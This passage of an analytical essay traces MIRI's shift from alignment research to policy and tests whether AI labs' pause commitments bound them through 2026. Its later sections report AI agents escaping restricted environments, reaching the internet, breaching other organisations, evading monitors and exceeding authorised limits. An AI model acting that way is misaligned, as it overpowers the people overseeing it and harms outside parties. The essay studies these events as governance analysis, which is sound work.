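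Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, dissented from the turn in a footnote to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and should remain a substantial focus, but should shift towards work that supports regulation, such as safety standards. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers in the laboratories than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

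### Shutting it down

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime, it asked governments and laboratories to install an "off-switch", meaning legal powers and technical controls over computing that would let them stop dangerous projects if they later chose to. It wanted to reach policymakers, their trusted advisers (especially those with a national security background) and the public.

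MIRI decided against building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities because it thought the abilities that worry it most can't really appear in a demonstration until it is too late. A group with this view can't wait for a decisive observation and then publicise it, so it has to persuade people by argument. This helps to explain why MIRI put so much of its effort into communications.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. The team worked on the basic theory of reasoning and goals, such as how to describe an agent that is part of the world it is thinking about. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. Its leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part ways.

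One member, Abram Demski (2024), wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had been out of a job for over a month, and the decision process had taken much of his research time that year. A reader asked why an organisation calling for a pause would drop the research that a pause is supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee answered that its leaders didn't have enough combined hope in this particular work to keep supporting it themselves, though the employee thought it did more good than harm. MIRI went on sponsoring some alignment research, and the employee expected it to sponsor more. By the end of the year another employee, commenting on a forum post by Roko, described the amount as much less than before.

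MIRI's new researchers worked on governance. In late 2025 its Technical Governance Team compared four ways governments might handle AI that is about to surpass people, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. According to MIRI (2026), the team also published a draft international agreement in November 2025 to show that governments could put a halt into practice. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. A member of Congress held it up in the chamber in January 2026.

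MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope of reaching people who don't yet worry about extinction. The same newsletter reported that Anthropic now thought it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, an option close to the off-switch MIRI had asked for.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed a year of incidents, including AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's controls and attacked other companies, without claiming vindication for any one prediction. In late October 2026, Soares told interviewers that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for ten years (Tech Times UK, *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out*, 2026). According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert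 Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, but doesn't think extinction is inevitable. He wants companies to stop training general-purpose systems and build narrow ones for uses such as cancer research.

### Did MIRI change its belief or its strategy?

MIRI had been pessimistic long before it turned to policy. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares gave people a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit impressed him, and fell again when the politics got worse and he lost confidence in some of the people involved.

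MIRI's staff also disagreed about how likely misaligned AI was to ruin the future. When a colleague surveyed them in about 2021, only five researchers answered. Three put the chance at 66% to 70%, and the other two put it at 96% and 98%.

The claim that alignment is too hard for the time left combines a belief about difficulty with a belief about time, and an outsider can't separate them by asking how hopeful someone is. If researchers had a fixed chance of solving alignment in each year before AGI arrives, a small yearly chance over many years could give the same overall odds as a larger yearly chance over a few years.

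| Chance of a solution in each year | Years until AGI | Chance of a solution in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 45% |
| 2% | 15 | 26% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% |
| 2% | 9 | 17% |

Halving the time left before AGI lowers the chance of solving alignment as much as halving the yearly chance of solving it. Someone whose estimate fell from 45% to 26% might have learned that alignment is twice as hard, or only that AGI is coming sooner.

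MIRI had come to expect AGI sooner. Bourgon wrote that it no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more years away. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years because one person estimated 52.

MIRI's view of how hard alignment is also seems to have changed. In 2020 Soares was still looking for a research plan that might work. By January 2024 he and Yudkowsky believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter and leave the problem to those smarter people. That is a much gloomier view of what today's researchers can do, although according to Bourgon's update, others at MIRI differ in how much hope they have.

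MIRI lost hope in its main research in 2020, spent two more years without a plan, and turned to governments only after seeing how people reacted to ChatGPT and the TIME article. Pessimism alone therefore doesn't explain the change. Bourgon wrote that the situation looked slightly less bleak than a year earlier because the public conversation had changed. He still thought that policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. So policy only had to look more promising than research, and this could be because research prospects had worsened, policy prospects had improved, or both.

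MIRI's turn to policy still depended on its belief that alignment is very hard. A MIRI employee wrote in reply to a commenter that he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. MIRI wanted a halt because it was pessimistic about alignment, and the events of 2023 led it to think that asking for one might work.

MIRI's position is also milder than Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. MIRI says that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, and it wants a halt while people learn how to build it safely. This is closer to Anthropic's near-pessimistic scenario, although Anthropic imagined everyone working on safety research during the halt, and Yudkowsky and Soares would rather have smarter people do that research.

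### The five questions

MIRI took two decisions, to give up its main research programme in 2020 and to put policy first in 2023.

| Question | Giving up the research | Turning to policy |
|---|---|---|
| What did somebody observe? | Slow progress inside MIRI | Rapid progress in AI, and a receptive public |
| At what level did it count? | When Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had "sufficient hope" | When policy looked better than the other plans MIRI knew |
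| Who decided? | Soares and Yudkowsky, mainly | MIRI's leaders |
| When was it visible, and was there time to act? | After about three years of work | Within about a year of ChatGPT, with AGI perhaps nine years away |
| What had MIRI promised to do? | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

Neither update refers to a condition that MIRI had announced beforehand. The closest is Soares's 2020 remark about giving up on work that goes slowly enough, which would serve as a rule for later projects. But he stated it while he was applying it, and he didn't say how slow is too slow. He also expected giving up to lead to new projects that could provide a basis for building the first AGI safely, but MIRI turned to policy instead.

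MIRI's turn shows that an organisation can change course without a signpost set in advance, and MIRI did so publicly and gave its reasons. The change was also fairly easy for MIRI as an organisation, since it spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and had no customers or shareholders to disappoint. Most of the burden fell on staff. One supporter of the turn predicted this in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, writing that people hired for their technical skill and their optimism about alignment might find it hard to switch to policy and outreach.

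A signpost would have helped outsiders mainly by letting them check the judgement. Christiano has said he may find out within 6 to 12 months that ARC's approach fails, so readers will be able to ask him about it. Nobody could have asked MIRI the same in 2019. In 2022 MIRI challenged the laboratories to publish their plans, during the two years when it had no plan of its own.

The halt that MIRI wants also needs a condition for ending. Bourgon says it should last until humanity's knowledge and justified confidence have "drastically changed" and people can keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. He admits that regulators might struggle to tell when it's safe to continue. Soares suggests pursuing human enhancement or software copies of human brains instead, partly to avoid that problem, since the risks are lower and it's much clearer what success would look like.

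### Whether the failure was MIRI's own

A commenter on the 2024 update argued that MIRI had drawn too strong a conclusion from its own failure. Perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic concepts. The commenter compared them with physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, because they wouldn't give up traditional notions of space and time. A field whose members all make the same mistake may appear stuck until someone corrects it, and then progress very quickly.

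This objection is strong when applied to the 2020 failure alone. Soares acknowledged that the theory or MIRI's execution might be to blame, and outsiders can't check because MIRI kept most of the work private. After the Agent Foundations team left, one reader said it would be interesting to see a postmortem of the team's work.

This objection is weaker against the turn as a whole, since a breakthrough would still have to come in time. Sudden progress does happen, but a plan can't depend on it, and MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about approaches that didn't share their concepts. A critic who had disagreed with MIRI since 2011 made a better point about its judgement. He had once thought MIRI overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and now thought it was probably overconfident that nobody could. Even so, he put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%,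 which he considered more than enough to justify something like a pause. If he's right, the case for MIRI's policy doesn't depend on its extreme estimate.

Others thought the announcement itself did harm, because it discouraged young people who might have worked on the problem. One reader who had found it demoralising replied that MIRI should still do what it thinks works. He intended to keep trying to prevent a catastrophe.

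### What speaking plainly costs

Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, save up its credibility and stay close to what policymakers already find reasonable. MIRI declined, partly because it thought many other groups were already doing this, and that people in those groups often agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also believed that audiences notice manipulation, and that only the full message would persuade anyone to take measures as drastic as a halt. It accepted that it might lose invitations in the short term and that it was probably making some mistakes.

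MIRI's credibility also depends on what happens in alignment research. A commenter worried that if the next few years brought apparent progress, real or fake, people would stop believing MIRI about anything else. The risk is real because current models often behave well. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI's case didn't depend entirely on alignment being extremely hard. Policymakers can more easily confirm that alignment is unsolved and experts disagree about how to solve it than they can confirm that a solution is generations away. The weaker claim is enough to make a halt worth considering, and it would still hold after a good deal of progress.

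Critics also complained that MIRI had stopped engaging with skilled opponents. One wrote in mid-2024 that the skeptic Matthew Barnett had put perhaps a hundred times as much effort into MIRI's arguments as MIRI had put into his, and warned that people like him would end up telling Congress that MIRI wasn't credible. Another participant thought MIRI should put policymakers new to the subject first, since their questions are different. MIRI had already promised in its strategy to keep talking to technical audiences, because only they could hold it to a high standard.

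The physicists Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded Gladstone AI and have advised the US government on AI risk, disagree with MIRI about tactics. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Asked about bombing rogue data centres, he said some things don't have to be said. The brothers expect an AI accident that kills many people to frighten the American and Chinese presidents into a direct agreement. They think the United States should have its means of enforcement ready by then. Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify that China has stopped doesn't exist yet.

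Bourgon had similarly written in 2024 that even if policymakers weren't receptive at first, MIRI could lay groundwork for them to build on after a major disaster that humanity survived. MIRI's off-switch and the Harrises' enforcement tools would both have to exist before the disaster, when few governments see paying for them as urgent.

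## What the laboratories promised to do, and what they have done

MIRI changed course without having promised to. The large laboratories had made promises, and in 2026 they had reasons to act. Between August and December, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, OpenAI shelved a model, and Anthropic postponed a large training run. But a company can pause because its computers aren't secure enough, so a pause would mean that it had found alignment very hard only if it paused because it no longer believed it could align its models.

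### Four kinds of promise

The companies have promised to tell the public, redirect research, pause their own work, and ask everyone to slow down or halt.

| Change of course | Who raised it | In what circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the public | Leike, for OpenAI's Superalignment team | The team misses its four-year goal |
| Tell the public | Anthropic, in its 2023 essay | Safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe |
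| Redirect research | Leike | The team's general approach proves misguided |
| Redirect research | Google DeepMind | A new paradigm replaces large-scale learning and search |
| Pause one's own work | Anthropic, until February 2026 | The required safeguards aren't ready for the next model |
| Change one's own releases | OpenAI | The harms of releasing models start to outweigh the benefits |
| Ask everyone to slow down or halt | OpenAI | "Critical junctures", or the approach of AI that improves itself |
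| Ask everyone to slow down or halt | Anthropic | The near-pessimistic scenario |

Leike made the plainest of these promises when he told Filan in an interview that "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". He thought even a failure by the team would be useful evidence, because experts disagree so much about how hard alignment is. A public admission would help other companies and governments decide what to do.

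OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) mostly covered what the whole industry should agree on. OpenAI wrote that independent review before training might become important at some point, and that the most advanced projects might have to limit how fast they add computing power. It wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model. It expected that projects would probably need to coordinate to "slow down at critical junctures", since AI that speeds up its own development could change the world surprisingly quickly. It thought a slowdown might be worthwhile even if nobody needed the time for alignment, so such a slowdown wouldn't show that alignment is hard.

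The same post listed arrangements that would have made a costly change of course easier, which Dewar would call hedging actions. OpenAI's charter had a clause about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them late in the development of AGI. The company capped its shareholders' returns, and its nonprofit could cancel its obligations to them if safety required it. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

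In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that experiments on safety could inform decisions such as "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI came closer to improving itself. It didn't say which results would lead it to argue for slowing down.

### The end of the Superalignment team

The Superalignment team was the first real test of these promises. In July 2023 OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the team. Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Leike, left the company in May 2024. Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI then told the rest of the team, which had about 25 members, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

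*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the Superalignment team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed each team's allocation every quarter, and teams could ask for extra between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

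One source said nobody ever defined how to calculate the 20%. The team wasn't told whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the last. The differences are large because OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in 2023, and its total was growing. Suppose, for example, that the company had 100 units of computing power in the first year and that this doubled every year.

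| Reading of the promise | Share of OpenAI's computing power in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

All three readings fit the wording. Under the third reading, a team with 1% of the company's computing power after ten months would be on schedule, so outsiders could not have proved a breach from the amount alone. The sources give strong evidence that OpenAI broke the spirit of the promise, and its decision to disband the team leaves little doubt.

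Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling for computing power. He was complaining about priorities, not reporting that alignment had turned out to be harder than he expected. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied by describing an approach that relied on testing the models the company was developing. Kahn contrasted this with theoretical work on making future models safe. So OpenAI redirected its research without announcing any result that called for the change.

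The promise to tell the public also depends on staff being free to speak. Kahn reported that people leaving OpenAI would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. Altman said he had been unaware of this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was correcting it. Anthropic has since committed in its policy not to impose agreements that discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI no longer has the team that would have had to report a missed goal.

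### How a frontier safety policy turns a promise into a rule

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell what the 20% promise required. A frontier safety policy tries to avoid this problem by having the company fill in the details beforehand, usually in five steps:

1. Name an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people without much training to make a biological weapon.
2. Test new models for it.
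3. List the safeguards that a model with this ability needs.
4. State what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.
5. Name who makes these decisions and who can change the policy.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, had a large part in the idea. Under the name ARC Evals, when it was still a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, it advised Anthropic on the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It has also compared the policies other companies later published. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version.

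In May 2025, Anthropic put AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of its levels of protection, into effect for the relevant models. ASL-3 protects mainly against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says its policy led it to build them because staff had to treat the safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. This is good evidence that a written rule can change what a company does.

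The rule is weakest at the top of the company, because it binds an engineer who wants to launch a model, but the company's leaders can rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that exists to keep the company to its mission.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

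The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In that case, the policy's system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, the commitment covered both development and deployment.

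Anthropic changed the policy several times before it dropped that commitment.

| Version | Date | Change that affects when Anthropic must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the commitment, but replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold, and allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
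| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each level before building models that need the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promises to delay only in two competitive situations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate |

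Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are sensible. For example, testing every three months had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. But nearly all of the changes gave the company more leeway.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the end of the pause commitment to a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

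The announcement added three practical reasons. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. This left Anthropic with little evidence to persuade other companies or governments. The second reason was that the political climate favoured competitiveness over regulation. The third was that one company might not be able to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

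That last reason is close to the one case in which a threshold is evidence of a very hard problem, although it concerned security, not alignment. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It could also have kept the rule and accepted that it might have to stop, but it changed the rule before reaching the higher levels.

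Anthropic's models were also getting close to a threshold related to alignment. Under the old policy, if a model could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later.

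### When version 3.0 still requires a delay

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix sets out commitments that depend on competitors, and only two of them require a delay:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The obligation ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
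- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

In a third case, where a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

If Anthropic and two other companies are within two months of each other and one of the others is careless, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay, however weak its own safety argument is. Anthropic isn't far enough ahead for the first commitment to apply, and the careless company rules out the second. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in this situation, which is also when a race is most dangerous. Amodei describes the industry in similar terms, with leading American companies rarely more than a few months apart.

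In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. In a second post under the same title, he says that people relied on the old promises in making important decisions, and calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites another critic's argument that a company makes an alarming admission when it doesn't trust itself to measure the abilities that might trigger a pause.

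Anthropic's collective-action argument is serious, but it would justify any company in continuing as long as one rival did, so if every laboratory adopted it, each could justify continuing by pointing to the others. The critics' argument also has a weakness. If nobody can meet the standard, a promise to stop might only remove the most careful company from the race, and Anthropic had already found that its thresholds did little to persuade anyone else. I think the critics are right that the change damaged trust, because some people had joined or supported Anthropic for a rule that was meant to bind it under pressure, and the company removed the rule because of that pressure.

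The new policy did add some things that outsiders can check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and it also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals, not hard commitments. One was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal in October, nearly three months early. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, still has the appendix on competitors.

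### What stops work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two main levels for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified those safeguards. As written, this is firmer than Anthropic's version 3.0, because it includes a halt and doesn't depend on who is ahead. But OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and kept its own protections stronger.

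Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. The company tests models for early warnings and then draws up a response plan. If the available safeguards may not be enough, the plan may include pausing deployment or further development, but the framework leaves that decision to the company.

Google DeepMind has gone further than the others in addressing a model that might deceive its developer. The February 2025 revision of its framework proposed automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning once the model became good enough at scheming to be a concern. The company said further measures might be needed if a model could scheme in ways that people couldn't monitor, and described these measures as a subject for research. Pachocki is now worried about this loss of monitoring. The framework doesn't require the company to stop if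 it happens.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's rule for the Critical level was first tested on 7 August, when the company decided that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It let some work on Astra continue in computing environments that met its new security standards, while many other tasks waited for their environments to be upgraded.

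OpenAI said that before starting the largest run it would do smaller-scale training to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". This made a training run depend on alignment. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI started the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold on it. The company hadn't said beforehand how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI's new monitoring rules were much more precise. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every step, and automated investigators follow up anything suspicious. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power spent on running the models it watches. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule has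 everything a good signpost needs, including an action that follows unless someone can show it isn't necessary, but it applies to a single task on a single day.

Anthropic also paused some work that summer, after disclosing that Claude models had breached three organisations during evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

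OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its own restricted environments, and they succeeded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, though OpenAI found no trivial way out that the agents could also hide from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

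The public learned of the restart about three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

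At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This was the closest any of the year's decisions came to a response to misalignment, because the fault lay in the model's behaviour and not in the software around it. But the decision concerned only one model, and by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. OpenAI would probably not have released another model so soon if it thought it had run out of ways to align them.

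### The call to slow down

Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for rules that would bind everyone. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for several risks, including loss of control and the automation of AI research. In September he went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wrote that he had come to think investment in safety wasn't enough unless capabilities advanced slowly enough for safety to keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

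This is a considerable change for Amodei, who had called AI's progress inexorable, but the reason he gave was a shortage of time, which doesn't make the problem itself harder. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

To slow down together, companies need an agreed measure of pace. In November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved and proposed it as such a measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure is better. Companies could compare it fairly easily if they used the same text, but it would miss abilities that models gain from later training, the source of much recent progress.

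That month METR also reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI itself was a large part of the reason. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, but the baseline is the pace of 2018 to 2024, so METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached it. On 19 November, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), on the Swedish site Techkoll, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. It added that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was criticising the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

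### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading the same day, after the largest initial public offering on record. On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay and announced that Anthropic would start pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. As Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported, it was also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

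Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help. Amodei proposed a law that would make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days.

He said the delay to pretraining was not a response to any particular incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was still unsatisfactory in January. He argued that six weeks is substantial when competitors are a few months apart. The delay looks smaller beside METR's estimate. At twice last year's speed, a year brings 104 weeks of progress at the old rate, and Anthropic would still make 92 weeks of progress if it stopped all improvement for six weeks. The delay affects only one stage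 of training.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. If AI needed six more generations once it began to improve itself, as he supposes, Anthropic's rule would add 84 days in total, while Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. The longer wait might give safety researchers time for useful work between generations, which suggests that the length of the delay matters more than the principle of delaying.

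*Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date and nobody would see the new one. Anthropic also decides when its own safety work is good enough. The newsletter found that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, of a delay of "more than a month" to pretraining, to protect the model's weights against theft. It accepted that there had been a real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the share sale, so the products it depended on that quarter came out on time.

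Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, whom Anthropic once counted as its closest allies.

### What each action responded to

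| Date in 2026 | Action | What prompted it | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | Competition, politics, and standards it couldn't meet alone | A safeguard out of reach |
| August | OpenAI pauses training and holds its largest run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical rating | An incident and missing safeguards |
| August | Anthropic pauses its higher-risk training environments | Claude's breaches of other organisations came to light | An incident |
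| September | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | A research model reached the internet | An incident |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably keep to its limits | Misalignment in one model |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining | Security and alignment work needed more time | Missing safeguards |
| November | Anthropic holds back general releases | Protection against misuse was too weak | Missing safeguards |

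None of these decisions followed from a finding that alignment is very hard, and written rules explain only a few of them. The Critical level mattered in August because of OpenAI's framework, but the company's September pause followed an accident, and Anthropic's November delay came nine months after it had dropped the rule that might have required one. Companies evidently pause without a rule, but they can end such a pause whenever they like.

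By early December 2026, no laboratory had declared that alignment was very hard. Anthropic became somewhat less confident, rating the risk from misalignment "very low" in July and "low" in September. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argued that a model was very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. It listed as limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Under the current policy, a worse rating requires Anthropic to explain its reasoning but doesn't by itself require it to stop.

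In November, Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on how well people build and govern AI. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the belief that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough, and says only this belief could justify Anthropic's strategy. He thinks good practice solves most of present systems' problems, but he doesn't expect Anthropic's standards to be adequate for much stronger systems. If he's right, a company could follow its own procedures well and still fail, and the pauses of 2026 would have given more time to the wrong kind of work.

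The same essay contains the clearest promise any of the large companies has made about what it would do if alignment proved very hard. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Unlike the commitments in the company's policy, this promise doesn't depend on competitors, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and Amodei didn't say what would change their minds. The prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors and cost it revenue, which is a much weaker warning than saying it might stop.

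## How specific each document is

Amodei has promised a definite action, stopping, but has not said what would trigger it. Other organisations have described a fairly clear condition but promised almost nothing if it is met. The table below applies the five questions from the two drug trials to nine documents. "Not stated" means only that the document leaves the matter open.

| Document | What would somebody observe? | At what level does it count? | Who decides? | When would it become visible? | What action follows? |
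|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Core views on AI safety* (2023) | Safety techniques fail | Not stated | Not stated | Perhaps suddenly, and it may be hard to spot | Publish the evidence, "sound the alarm", perhaps join a general halt |
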